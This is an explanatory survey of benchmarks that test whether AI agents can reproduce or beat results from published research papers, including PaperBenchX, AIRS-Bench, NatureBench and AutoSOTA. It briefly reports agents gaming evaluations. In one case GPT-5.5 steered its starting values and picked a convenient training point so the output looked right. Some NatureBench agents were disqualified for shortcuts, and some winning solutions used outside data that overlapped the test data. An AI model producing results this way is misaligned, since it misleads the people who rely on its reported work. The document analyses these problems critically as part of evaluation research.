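*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu et al., 2026) applies the idea of PaperBench outside machine learning. Its 93 tasks come from electromagnetics, photonics (the control of light in small devices), chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics, and most require specialised simulation software. To reproduce a result about a phone antenna, for instance, the agent has to model the antenna, choose suitable numerical settings and simulate the radio waves.

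Experts first solved each of the 93 tasks themselves, so all of them are possible. As in PaperBench, the agent submits a package, and the researchers run it again from scratch. Each task's rubric, with a median of 38 items, covers modelling, execution and validation, which means analysing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. A task counts as fully reproduced if the score is above 90%. GPT-5.6-sol graded the items that needed judgement, although it was also one of the ten agents in the comparison.

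| Agent | Mean score | Fully reproduced (of 93) | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 59.1% | 13 | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.1% | 9 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.5% | 7 | 59.9% | 57.5% | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8% | 7 | 51.1% | 51.9% | 37.1% |
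| HY3 | 27.5% | 2 | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

GPT-6-Astra's mean score is 59%, but it gets nearly everything right on some papers and much less on others. It scored above 90% on 13 tasks. If it passed each of 38 equally weighted items independently with a probability of 0.59, its chance of scoring that high on a given task would be about six in a million. The paper's subject explains part of this variation. Averaged over all ten agents, scores range from 34% for radio filters to 84% for materials science.

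On 71 of the tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction. In one typical failure, on a task about a device that guides light into a chip, GPT-6-Astra received full marks for execution but 42% for validation. Its simulation ran properly, but the output did not support the paper's claim. These are not machine-learning papers, and agents have presumably seen far more machine-learning code than antenna models, so the low success rates may not carry over to machine learning.

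### Partial credit or a numerical match

The best argument for partial credit is that it shows where attempts fail. Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 each fully reproduce seven tasks on PaperBenchX, but the rubric shows that Opus 5 usually gets further and that all three lose the most points at validation. This information is useful for improving the agents. Reinforcement learning also needs partial credit, because if almost every attempt scores zero, the reward doesn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

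A matching result can also come from the wrong method. One Replica task is based on a paper in which a neural network learns to produce a regular rhythm. GPT-5.5 chose starting values that pushed the network towards the right behaviour, then picked a point in training when the output looked right. A rubric that also covers the method may catch this, while a test that compares only the final figure might miss it.

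But partial credit rewards code that looks right, which is a poor guide to whether it works. Starace and colleagues admit that nobody can fully judge code of this size without running it. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence because their tests ran the code. Of the 304 attempts in which an agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 53 (17%) fully reproduced what the paper showed.

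A numerical match is harder to achieve with work that only looks plausible, but it requires a sensible tolerance, a published score that the method really produces, and some check on where the agent's number came from. Hans and Bilionis's fixed limits are a good example of combining the two approaches, since they caught two weak matches that had passed every check on the agent's records.

The right measure depends on what someone wants to know. In the invented attempt at the leaf paper, a developer can learn from the score of 79% that the code is fine and the training was too short. The score doesn't help a plant scientist who wants to know whether patch-pasting adds three points, because the attempt produced no evidence about that.

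## Matching the published score without being shown the method

PaperBench and RECLAIM give the agent a paper to follow, but a hidden-method test withholds the paper, so the agent may use any method. The two main hidden-method tests are *AIRS-Bench*, from February 2026, and *NatureBench*, from June. Scores on *AIRS-Bench* have risen quickly, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to better models, because researchers changed other conditions at the same time.

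### What the agents had to do in AIRS-Bench

The 20 tasks come from 17 papers. Nine of the tasks are about text, such as answering questions about a passage. Five are about predicting the properties of molecules, three are forecasting problems, and three involve computer code or arithmetic.

The agent receives a description of the problem, the data and the program that will score its predictions. It gets no starter code and doesn't know the published score. On SVAMP, the collection of arithmetic problems, it has to write a program that answers the 300 test questions rather than answer them itself, usually by training a model or adapting a pretrained one. The program must produce a file with the answers in the right order.

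Meta's researchers started at least ten runs of every agent on every task. Each run lasted 24 hours on one H200, an Nvidia chip for data centres. The researchers supplied a set of pretrained models, none newer than 2021, but the agents could also download others, so the 2021 limit was not strict.

The researchers tested six language models in up to three ways. In the one-shot version, the model writes a single solution and submits it. In greedy search, it writes several solutions, repairs the ones that crash and keeps improving whichever scores best on training data it has held back. The researchers also tested two of the models with ReAct, in which the model develops one solution step by step, for a total of 14 agents. The table shows the share of runs that produced a valid submission and the average normalised score, where 0 is the worst submission by any agent and 1 is the published score.

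| Model | One-shot: valid | One-shot: score | Greedy: valid | Greedy: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.161 | 80.0% | 0.402 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.0% | 0.077 | 84.0% | 0.400 |
| o3-mini | 64.0% | 0.171 | 85.6% | 0.391 |
| GPT-4o | 18.3% | 0.057 | 78.1% | 0.309 |
| CWM | 12.3% | 0.041 | 73.5% | 0.287 |
| Devstral | 5.8% | 0.018 | 50.0% | 0.179 |

Getting any valid result was a large part of the difficulty. The average agent submitted one in 55% of its runs. A run without a valid submission scores zero, so the average score mixes reliability with quality, and dividing it by the share of valid runs roughly isolates quality. For gpt-oss-120b, the result is about 0.50 with both one-shot (0.161/0.325) and greedy search (0.402/0.80). Search seems to have helped this model mostly by increasing how often it submitted a valid result. However, the one-shot estimate is probably too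 high, since its few valid submissions are likely to be on the easier tasks.

Agents that reliably made valid submissions didn't necessarily score well. Meta's CWM model using ReAct had the highest share of valid submissions, 91.0%, but its average score was only 0.302.

### How close they came

Most results fell between the worst submission and the published score, and only 1.58% beat the published score. With 14 agents, 20 tasks and ten runs each, that would be about 44 of 2,800 runs. The best average, 0.402, does not mean that the agent matched 40% of the published scores.

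These successes came on four tasks. Agents reached 93.1% against a published 90.5% when classifying how two sentences are related, and a correlation of 0.89 against 0.85 when rating how similar two sentences are. On WinoGrande, where the program must work out which of two things a sentence refers to, they reached 88% against 85%. In forecasting demand for shared rides, their error was 1.153 against a published 1.185. On the other 16 tasks, no run beat the published score.

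*AIRS-Bench* also rates the agents with the Elo system from chess, treating the published scores as one more player. The published scores have a rating of 1674, and the best agent has 1146. Under the Elo formula, the chance that the higher-rated player wins a single comparison is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(1674 - 1146)/400}} \approx 0.95$$

So a typical run of the best agent would lose to the published score about 19 times out of 20.

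Scores varied widely between tasks. Agents using greedy search averaged 0.67 on the five easiest tasks and 0.03 on the five hardest. The five hardest were SVAMP, writing programs, finding code, answering questions about company finances and forecasting web traffic.

These figures were already dated when they appeared. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025, and the test included no Claude or Gemini model. It is better to treat 0.402 as a starting point than as an estimate of what agents could do in 2026.

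### Later results on the same tasks

One month later, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reported that an agent built on a Gemini 3 model did much better, beating the published score on 11 of the 20 tasks. The researchers then read the code of all 11 winning solutions and found that only six were clean. The other five had problems such as using outside data that overlapped with the test data.

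| Task with a clean win | Improvement on the published score |
|---|---|
| Molecules: spatial extent of the electrons | 29% |
| Molecules: free energy | 26% |
| Molecules: internal energy | 22% |
| Shared-ride forecasting | 10% |
| Molecules: heat capacity | 8% |
| WinoGrande | 6% |

Six clean wins out of 20 is still a clear improvement on the original four, especially because this agent had three attempts per task, compared with at least 140 originally. But it also used eight H200 chips for about 72 hours per run, or 576 chip-hours, which is 24 times the original computing allowance.

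Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested the effect of extra computing by running the same Gemini model on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. After 24 hours with one chip, the agent placed on average at the 57th percentile of the human entrants. With eight chips it reached the 72nd, and after 72 hours the 76th. These are different tasks, but extra computing probably also helped on *AIRS-Bench*.

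How the agent judges its own work matters about as much. In the original set-up, each agent held back some training data, tested its solutions on it and reported the score, so a bug or a lucky split could make a poor solution look like the best one. In *AIRA2*, the harness scores the solutions instead. It hides the labels of 20% of the training data, then uses half of them to score every solution and the other half to pick the final one. Without this change, the agent's average place in the Kaggle contests stayed at about the 57th percentile between 24 and 72 hours, even with eight chips.

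A fairer comparison with February comes from *AI Research Preference Models* (August 2026), another paper from Meta. It returns to the original limits of one H200, 24 hours and ten runs per task, with the same greedy search. The average score with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, was 0.684, while the best comparable figure in February was 0.402.

The paper's own contribution is a way to choose which solutions to run, and it raises the score a little further. Writing a solution takes minutes, but running one can take hours, so the agent can write many more solutions than it can run. Here it writes 15 at a time, a language model compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. This raised the average to 0.711. A second version, which first spends up to five minutes on small trial experiments, reached 0.729. If the agent could always pick the candidate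 with the best validation score, it would get 0.748, so choosing better among the same candidates could add little more.

Both gains are small next to the jump from 0.402 to 0.684. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either version had about a 59% chance of beating a run without it, and the confidence intervals only just exclude 50%. The jump is too large to be noise, but not all of it comes from a better language model. The August experiments also used the new way of judging solutions, and the normalised score depends on the worst submission among the agents compared, which may differ between the two papers.

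The August agents also set two new best scores. On WinoGrande, one run reached 94.1%, up from 90.4% for *AIRA2*. On SVAMP, one run solved 95.7% of the problems, compared with the published 94.2%. That lead is only four or five problems out of 300 and could be luck, but in February the agents had barely beaten the worst submission on this task. Both runs used pretrained Qwen2.5 models from 2024, which are newer than anything in the original store. The SVAMP target had seemed impossible because it came from GPT-4, but an agent could reach it once it had a good enough pretrained model.

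### How a Nature paper becomes a task

*NatureBench* applies the same kind of test to the natural sciences. Its builders, at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, started with about 5,500 items published between 2022 and 2025 in ten Nature-family journals, excluding *Nature* itself. Language-model agents did most of the sorting and building, and people confirmed the important corrections.

| Step | Papers left |
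|---|---|
| Collect everything from the ten journals | about 5,500 |
| Remove news, reviews and other non-research items | about 2,500 |
| Keep papers with a suitable task, metric and dataset | about 200 |
| Download the data and check it | about 180 |
| Build a working task | about 160 |
| Remove tasks that turn out to be faulty | 90 |

The third step excluded most research articles. To pass, a paper had to contribute to machine learning and claim the best result on some measure of quality, which ruled out papers that only claimed a faster or cheaper method. A program had to be able to calculate the score without human judgement. The data had to be public, complete and no larger than 50 gigabytes. Of the 90 papers left, 78 come from three journals: *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Nature Methods* and *Nature Computational Science*. The results therefore apply to a narrow type of paper, with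 modest data and a clear score to beat, and not to most of what these journals publish.

The builders also had to hide the method. Released files often reveal it, so the builders kept only those that define the task, whatever method someone uses to solve it. For the leaf paper, they would keep the photographs, the botanist's labels and the split into training and test data. They would remove the images with patches pasted into them, which exist only if someone uses patch-pasting, and the trained weights. If the plant scientists had cropped all the photographs in the same way for every method they compared, the cropped versions could stay.

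One task is to find genes associated with cancer. The agent gets eight gene networks, 64 measurements for each gene, and labels for some of the genes. It has to predict the remaining labels. The files don't name the paper or describe its approach.

Before any agent attempted a task, 36 automated checks tested for problems such as missing files and leaked answers. In one, the builders submitted the correct answers as predictions to confirm that the scoring program gave them a nearly perfect score.

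The agent has four hours for each task and cannot search the web. It gets a consumer graphics card (an RTX 3090 or 4090) on 70 tasks, a more powerful data-centre chip on 17, and no graphics card on the other three. This is far less computing power than in *AIRS-Bench*, but here the agent sees its exact test score after every submission, so it can tell when it has passed the target.

### How often agents matched the Nature papers

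*NatureBench* ran each of 12 models once on every task. A model again matches a paper if its relative gap is at least 0, and surpasses it if the gap is above 0.1.

| Model | Matched (of 90) | Surpassed (of 90) | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 (47.8%) | 16 (17.8%) | −0.007 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 (44.4%) | 13 (14.4%) | −0.055 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 (41.1%) | 14 (15.6%) | −0.058 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34 (37.8%) | 14 (15.6%) | −0.083 |
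| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 (36.7%) | 11 (12.2%) | −0.061 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 30 (33.3%) | 10 (11.1%) | −0.103 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27 (30.0%) | 8 (8.9%) | −0.142 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 26 (28.9%) | 9 (10.0%) | −0.121 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26 (28.9%) | 7 (7.8%) | −0.150 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 (27.8%) | 8 (8.9%) | −0.123 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 (26.7%) | 4 (4.4%) | −0.242 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 12 (13.3%) | 1 (1.1%) | −0.401 |

Even the best agent missed the published score on more than half of the tasks, but its median gap from that score was less than 1%. Agents no longer had much trouble producing a result. The program could score each model's submissions on at least 93% of the tasks, although a second language model later disqualified some of them because the agents had taken shortcuts.

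The ranking may be unfair to some models. Nine of the 12 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, but only two of those nine are Anthropic's. Changing the harness made a large difference on CORE-Bench, so models from Moonshot or DeepSeek might have done better in harnesses designed for them.

Cost varied more than performance. Claude Opus 4.7 cost an average of $21.65 per task, or about $45 for each score it matched. GPT-5.5 matched only three fewer scores and cost about $14 for each one it matched. These costs cover the language model but not the graphics cards.

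The tasks fall into six fields. The table gives the match rate of the median agent among the ten that *NatureBench* analysed in detail and the results of Claude Opus 4.7.

| Field | Tasks | Median agent matched | Opus 4.7 matched | Opus 4.7 surpassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 60.0% | 3 | 0 |
| Protein biology | 16 | 37.5% | 9 | 2 |
| Cellular omics (large-scale measurements of cells) | 31 | 35.5% | 17 | 7 |
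| Physical modelling | 13 | 26.9% | 6 | 4 |
| Molecular design | 11 | 18.2% | 5 | 2 |
| Biomedical modelling | 14 | 17.9% | 3 | 1 |

The agents found roughly the same fields hard, which suggests that the differences between fields come from the tasks and not from one model's gaps in knowledge. Some fields have very few tasks, however. Relational reasoning looks easiest, but it has only five tasks. Ten of the 12 agents matched the published score on exactly three of them, and none surpassed it on any. The evidence that biomedical modelling is hard is stronger, since even the best agent on those 14 tasks, GPT-5.5, matched the published score on only five.

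On 22 June 2026, the public leaderboard of *NatureBench* still listed ten configurations, with the same top scores as the paper. It did not include later models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6-Astra. In each of its four pairs of successive models from the same company, the newer model matched more papers than the older one: 10 more for Claude Opus, 11 for GLM, 15 for GPT and 18 for MiniMax. Unless progress has stopped, the best agents of December 2026 would probably match well over half of the papers.

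Agents did worse in a smaller test from August. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared 12 agent set-ups with the best human results on six machine-learning tasks. Only 10 of the 72 combinations reached the human result, and eight of those were on GoEmotions, a task about recognising emotions in written comments. The human result on that task may just be weak, since eight of the 12 set-ups reached it. On the other five tasks, the agents succeeded twice in 60 tries, so leaving out GoEmotions lowers the success rate from 14% to 3%. On one forecasting task, even the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than the human one. With so few tasks, the success rate can depend more on which tasks are chosen than on which agent is tested.

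### What happened when the agents also got the paper

An agent may score badly on a task because it chose a poor method or because the task is missing a file that the paper's method needs. To find faults that would make its tasks unfair, *NatureBench* used a "reproduce mode", in which the agent also gets the paper and has to follow its method faithfully. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted every task in this mode.

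After people had reviewed the findings, the builders dropped 45 badly flawed tasks, and another 17 needed minor repairs. The flaws included incomplete data, leaked answers, and scoring programs that didn't calculate what the paper had reported. Ninety tasks remained, so about a third of those that reached this stage were unusable, even though they had passed all the automated checks and an earlier round of trial runs. *AIRS-Bench* checked its targets by hand but does not report running the published methods, so some of its 16 unbeaten targets could have similar problems.

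On the final 90 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced only 30 papers, counting a relative gap of at least −0.05 as a success. Without the paper, it matched 33 under the stricter requirement of a gap of at least 0. The table applies the looser threshold to both modes.

| Model | Without the paper | With the paper, following its method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 of 90 | 21 of 90 |

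Agents surprisingly do worse when they are given the paper, but the two modes also set different tasks. An agent given the paper has to use its method, which may have needed days of training on better hardware, while an agent without the paper can use whatever works within four hours.

Suppose patch-pasting takes ten hours to train on the agent's graphics card. An agent without the paper might adapt a pretrained image model in one hour and get 91%. The same agent in reproduce mode would start the long training run, stop it after four hours and get 85%. The agent would look worse at reproducing the paper than at solving the problem, even though it might have made no mistakes.

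The records support this explanation, at least for DeepSeek. It failed to produce a result on one task without the paper and on 29 with it. *NatureBench* attributes this to heavier training and more complicated software. Among the runs that produced a result, DeepSeek's success rate was almost the same in both modes, at 29 of 89 (33%) without the paper and 21 of 61 (34%) with it. The tasks it finished may have been the easier ones, so this doesn't prove that time was the only problem, but it leaves little reason to think that reading the paper did harm.

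Chance may also account for some of the drop, because each model attempted each task only once in each mode. If the two sets of runs were independent, the 12-point drop for Opus would have a standard error of about 7 points. Using the same tasks in both modes should reduce the noise, and both models did worse with the paper, so the drop is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The low numbers are not good evidence against the papers either. Between them, the two models reproduced 35 of the 90 and failed on the other 55. The builders examined these failures and attributed them mostly to too little time or computing, or to agents simplifying the method. For some tasks, they could also check that the scoring program gave the published score when run on the paper's released predictions. Where they couldn't do that and neither agent succeeded, nobody has shown that the published score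 is attainable under the conditions of the test.

To find out whether a paper helps an agent, the builders would need a third mode, in which the agent has the paper but is free to ignore it. The agent could then borrow one idea and skip the time-consuming parts, as a human researcher short on time probably would. A longer time limit in reproduce mode would also show how many failures were due only to unfinished training runs.

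## Why beating a published score need not mean a better method

An agent can beat a published score without finding a better method than the paper's. It may only have used a newer pretrained model, combined several models or trained on more suitable data. All four wins on *AIRS-Bench* have explanations of this kind, and so do most of the matches on *NatureBench*.

### What a score measures

A score measures how one complete system performs on one dataset. That system includes the paper's method, a pretrained model, a training set, compute time on a particular chip, and some amount of tuning. A better method improves results when everything else stays the same, and it should also help on other datasets.

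Suppose an agent gets the leaf photographs without the paper. It fine-tunes a large pretrained network, evens out the colours of the photographs, and scores 93.0%. The plant scientists got 91.0% with patch-pasting and a smaller network. Someone then trains the large network with patch-pasting and gets 93.5%. Let F(a, c) be the score of method a under conditions c. Here a₁ is colour adjustment, a₀ is patch-pasting, c₁ is the large network and c₀ the small one. The agent's lead is the sum of two differences:

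$$F(a_1,c_1) - F(a_0,c_0) = \underbrace{F(a_1,c_1) - F(a_0,c_1)}_{93.0-93.5\,=\,-0.5} + \underbrace{F(a_0,c_1) - F(a_0,c_0)}_{93.5-91.0\,=\,2.5}$$

Suppose a published record was set with patch-pasting, and an agent beats it using colour adjustment on a larger network. If the larger network adds 2.5 points and colour adjustment is half a point worse than patch-pasting, the agent beats the record by two points with a worse method. A hidden-method test would measure only the two-point gain, because nobody runs patch-pasting on the larger network.

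Researchers have several ways to separate a method from its conditions.

| Check | What it means for the leaf photographs |
|---|---|
| Equal computing and data | Both methods get the large network, the same 8,000 photographs and the same training time |
| An equally tuned baseline | Anyone who tries 50 settings for colour adjustment also tries 50 for patch-pasting |
| Removing one component at a time | Train again without colour adjustment, then again without the pretrained weights |
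| Several seeds | Train each version five times and compare the averages |
| Other datasets | Compare both methods on potato and apple leaves |

Removing components, which researchers call ablation, can mislead when two components do the same job. Suppose the agent also varied the brightness of the photographs during training. Either component alone might make the model insensitive to lighting, so removing just one would barely lower the score, and neither would seem to matter. Removing both might lower the score by two points.

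A higher score on one dataset is weak evidence that a new method is better because, barring a tie, one of the two methods must score higher. If the methods are equally good and ties don't occur, the new one wins on all of k independent datasets with probability (1/2)^k, which is 50% for one dataset and about 3% for five.

These checks take much more compute than setting a record. Comparing the full system, the baseline and three versions with a component removed, using five seeds on each of five datasets, takes 125 training runs, while setting a record takes one. An agent gets no credit for the other 124 runs in a hidden-method test, which is one reason for tests of method invention such as MLS-Bench.

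### The four wins on AIRS-Bench

The table shows what the agents and the published papers did on the four tasks. RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5 are pretrained language models.

| Task | Published result | Agent's best result |
|---|---|---|
| SICK, relation between two sentences (accuracy) | 0.905, one fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.931, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large combined by a third model |
| SICK, similarity of two sentences (rank correlation) | 0.85, RoBERTa-large with a new loss function | 0.89, weighted average of three models |
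| WinoGrande (accuracy) | 0.85, T5-3B | 0.88, DeBERTa-v3-large |
| Ride-share forecasting (error, lower is better) | 1.185, general model never tuned on this dataset | 1.153, recurrent network trained on it |

On the first SICK task, the agent combined two language models by stacking. It split the training data into five parts and trained five copies of each model, leaving out a different part each time. Each copy then predicted the part it had not been trained on. The agent trained a logistic regression, a much simpler model, on these predictions to combine the two language models. For the test sentences, it averaged the outputs of each model's five copies before combining the two models. It therefore used ten trained networks, where Kalouli and colleagues (2023) had used one.

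*AIRS-Bench* calls the agent's use of stacking an "original solution", but stacking is a standard technique in data-science competitions. The harness's prompts even began by telling the model that it was a "Kaggle grandmaster attending a competition". Both systems trained on the same labelled data, the original SICK training set, but they did not use equal computing. *AIRS-Bench* also reports no ablation, although the agent had already trained the models needed for one. DeBERTa alone might account for most of the gain, with stacking adding little.

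The similarity result also comes from combining models. Huang and colleagues (2024) had proposed CoSENT, a loss function (the formula that penalises mistakes during training) designed to rank sentence pairs correctly. The agent instead averaged two fine-tuned RoBERTa models and an existing model, Sentence-BERT, that it left unchanged. If M models have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the error of their average has the variance

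$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

If the errors of three models each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.7, averaging the models' predictions gives an error variance of 0.8σ², which is 20% less than for one model. Averaging helps with almost any set of comparably good models, so a fair test of CoSENT would compare the agent's ensemble with one that includes a CoSENT model.

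The two systems may also have performed different tasks. CoSENT produces sentence embeddings, meaning it converts each sentence separately into a list of numbers, so a search engine can prepare millions of sentences in advance. A model that reads both sentences together is usually more accurate but has to run again for every pair. If the agent's RoBERTa models read the sentences together, they solved an easier problem. Papers on sentence embeddings also often test on SICK without training on it, so the agent may have had an advantage in training data too.

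### An outdated record on WinoGrande

Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a gap and two candidate words to fill it, such as "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because the _ was too small." The target score of 0.854 comes from *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which fine-tuned T5-3B to judge each of the two completed sentences. That score is for the development set, the part of the data that researchers use while building a model. Another version in the paper scored 0.865 on that set, and the submitted model scored 0.846 on the hidden test set.

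Higher scores had already been published when the agent reached 0.88. *UnifiedQA* (2020), which appeared two months after the T5-3B result, reports 90.2% for another fine-tuned T5 model. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) lists 91.3% for a 2021 system by Lourie and colleagues. *AIRS-Bench* evidently missed both when checking its targets.

The figures may come from different sentences, because the test labels are not public and many researchers report results on the 1,267 development sentences instead (*WinoWhat*, 2025). But Lin and colleagues' own model differed by only 0.8 points between the two sets, which is less than the standard error of 0.9 points for a score of 88% on 1,267 sentences. The choice of set is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of more than three points, and the agent beat an old entry rather than the state of the art.

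Of the later results on this task, the 90.4% that Hambardzumyan and colleagues counted as a clean win is still below 91.3%. The 94.1% from August 2026 is above it and about equal to the human accuracy of 94.0% reported in *WinoGrande* (2019).

The agent's result is fairly sound as a comparison with T5-3B alone. DeBERTa-v3-large has roughly 0.4 billion parameters and T5-3B has three billion, so size can't explain the gain, and ordinary fine-tuning has few components to ablate. But most of the credit belongs to the people who pretrained DeBERTa in 2021, since the agent's contribution was to choose their model.

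### A specialist against a generalist

The ride-share dataset contains 2,304 hourly series on Uber and Lyft in New York, covering about three weeks in late 2018. The task is to forecast the next 48 hours. Gong and colleagues (2025) obtained the published error with a general forecasting model that they had trained on other data and applied here without tuning. The agent instead trained a model on the ride-share data, using a bidirectional GRU, an older type of network that reads a series step by step in both directions.

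This comparison fails the equal-data check. The agent's error was only 2.7% lower even with this advantage, which arguably reflects well on the general model. A fair comparison would fine-tune the general model on the ride-share series too, or test both models on a dataset neither had seen. The agent's network would probably do badly on an unseen dataset, because it was trained on only three weeks of taxi rides.

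*AIRS-Bench* does not report testing any of the four solutions on another dataset, and choosing the best of many runs may have increased the margin by which each beat the published score.

### How agents matched the Nature papers

*NatureBench* looked for this pattern in 900 runs by ten agents on 90 tasks. For each run, it compared the agent's method with the published one and recorded the main reason for the result. About 290 runs (32.2%) matched the published score.

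| Main reason for success | Share of successes | Runs (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Recasting the problem as ordinary supervised prediction | 45.5% | 132 |
| Optimisation and tuning | 17.6% | 51 |
| Engineering of the pipeline | 11.0% | 32 |
| Pretraining or a larger model | 8.6% | 25 |
| A method aligned with the paper's | 9.0% | 26 |
| A different method based on knowledge of the field | 8.3% | 24 |

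*NatureBench* calls the first four rows engineering-driven, and together they make up 82.7% of the successes. Supervised prediction means learning from labelled examples, as the leaf model does. In the cancer-gene task, for example, a specialised method might pass information along the links of the gene networks. An agent could instead describe each gene with a list of numbers, such as its measurements and how many of its neighbours are known cancer genes, and train a standard classifier on these lists. This loses much of the information in the network but is quick to build and rarely breaks.

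The 45.5% doesn't mean that recasting is an especially good strategy. Agents used supervised prediction in 41.4% of all runs, so it would account for a large share of the successes even if it worked no better than other strategies.

Agents may do better when they choose the paper's type of method, but the evidence is weak. Runs that used the same broad family of methods as the paper matched its score 37.7% of the time, against 29.6% for the others. Given the overall rate of 32.2%, about 290 runs must have used the paper's family and 610 must not have. The difference of 8.1 points would have a standard error of 3.4 points if all runs were independent, but ten agents attempted the same 90 tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger. Papers that used ordinary methods may also have had easier targets, which would produce the same difference.

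The 610 or so failures had these causes:

| Cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong choice of method | 45.1% |
| Other problems with the method | 16.0% |
| Too little time or computing | 24.4% |
| Other problems with execution | 4.3% |
| Poor strategy | 7.0% |
| Misunderstanding the task | 3.1% |

Agents seem to understand what they have to predict and can usually write a program that predicts it, but they often choose a method that is too weak or run out of their four hours before a good one finishes training. Labeling a method a success or a mistake involves some hindsight, though. A simple classifier counts as a successful recasting of the task if it reaches the published score, but the same classifier may count as a wrong choice if it falls short on another task. Showing that the choice caused the failure would require a second run with a better method.

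An agent can also match or far exceed a published score by ignoring part of the original problem. A paper may balance several goals, while *NatureBench* scores each dataset on one primary metric. If the plant scientists wanted a model that was accurate and small enough for a farmer's phone, an agent could beat their accuracy with a network too large for the phone. *NatureBench* gives this as one possible explanation for very large leads over published scores.

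### AutoSOTA and the automatic search for records

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of eight cooperating agents that starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve the result. The researchers began with 2,347 recent papers that had public code and tried 745 of them. They dropped papers whose software would not install or whose experiment took more than four GPU-hours, which left 125. The system improved the results of 105 of these, or 84%, in about five hours per paper. That is 14% of the 745, though some of the others were dropped only because their experiments needed too much compute.

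AutoSOTA first installs the software and runs the unchanged code to get its own baseline. It then reads the code, searches the literature and lists at least ten ideas. For each idea, it saves a copy of the code, makes the change, runs the evaluation and keeps the new version if the score is better. If the last three ideas only adjusted parameters, the next one must change the method's structure. If a structural change lowers the score at first, AutoSOTA gives it up to five more attempts before going back to the earlier version.

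This is a better comparison than a hidden-method test offers, because the old and new versions run on the same machine and start from the same code. Fixed rules also forbid changing the evaluation script, the data or the split, or doing much worse on the paper's other metrics. But they don't require equal computing time, repeated seeds, a retuned baseline or a second dataset.

The paper's introduction gives an average gain of nearly 10%. The 105 gains in its results table average about 7.5%, with a median of 2.7%, and 23 of them are below 1%, the smallest being 0.02%. The table gives one percentage per paper and no spread between seeds, so readers cannot tell which of the small gains are real. The search also keeps whichever version scores best in the paper's own evaluation, and Li and colleagues do not report checking the winners on data not used to select them.

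Of the 125 attempts, 105 brought a valid improvement. The paper classifies 64 of these as algorithmic and 41 as parameter tuning. The algorithmic changes gained 8.8% on average and the tuning 5.7%. The paper describes some of the improvements in detail, and they differ a lot in what they show about the method.

| Paper's subject | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster text generation (FR-Spec) | Fixed a bug and removed delays in the code | 675 to 765 tokens per second |
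| Effect of mutations on protein binding | Mixed in predictions from FoldX, an older physics program | Correlation from 0.490 to 0.566 |
| Planning delivery routes (MoSES) | More computing per problem, plus classical route repairs | Excess over the best route from 0.914% to 0.444% |
| Forecasting share prices (Neural MJD) | More random samples, drawn in opposite pairs, and a reweighted loss | Error from 17.1 to 14.1 |

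In FR-Spec, a small, fast component drafts several words, and the full language model then checks them. The code reused the wrong list of drafted words after each check, so the model rejected more drafts than it should have. Fixing this bug produced the largest part of the gain. The result is useful, but it comes from implementing the original idea better, not from a new idea. The published experiments may therefore have understated FR-Spec's performance.

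The protein result is another ensemble. The FoldX predictions were already in the authors' files, but because of a difference in spacing, only 63% of the mutations matched. AutoSOTA fixed this and tried different mixtures, and 60% of the paper's model with 40% FoldX worked best. If AutoSOTA chose the mixture using the same proteins it reports results on, the gain is somewhat too high. But choosing one number is unlikely to explain the whole jump from 0.490 to 0.566, and a fixed mixture would be easy to check on new proteins.

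Li and colleagues report a 51.4% improvement on delivery routes because the excess length fell by about half. The routes themselves became only about 0.5% shorter, and computing time rose from 3.7 to 103 seconds, a trade-off they acknowledge. To show that the changes improve the method, they would have to give the original program 103 seconds as well.

The forecasting result looks most like a better method. Drawing random samples in opposite pairs is a known way to reduce noise in simulations, and it worked better than drawing more samples. The reported gain of 19% is relative to the paper's published error of 17.4, but the gain is 17.7% relative to AutoSOTA's rerun of the same code.

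### When engineering is progress

Human researchers also set records through engineering. Lin and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out that model size alone explained their WinoGrande record, and they had no budget to try the larger T5-11B. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* attributes much of the progress on such tasks to larger models and more training data, without new architectures. Most of the papers behind *NatureBench* adapt established methods to a new scientific problem. It would be unreasonable to dismiss an agent's result as engineering when the record it beat was also engineering.

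A simple method that beats a complicated one is also a real finding. If an agent matches a specialised model from a Nature journal within four hours by training a standard classifier on the same data, then reaching that score doesn't require the specialised model. Researchers would want to know this before building on that model. But the result doesn't show that the specialised part is useless, because adding it to the agent's classifier might raise the score further. The tests described here don't require the agent to run that experiment.

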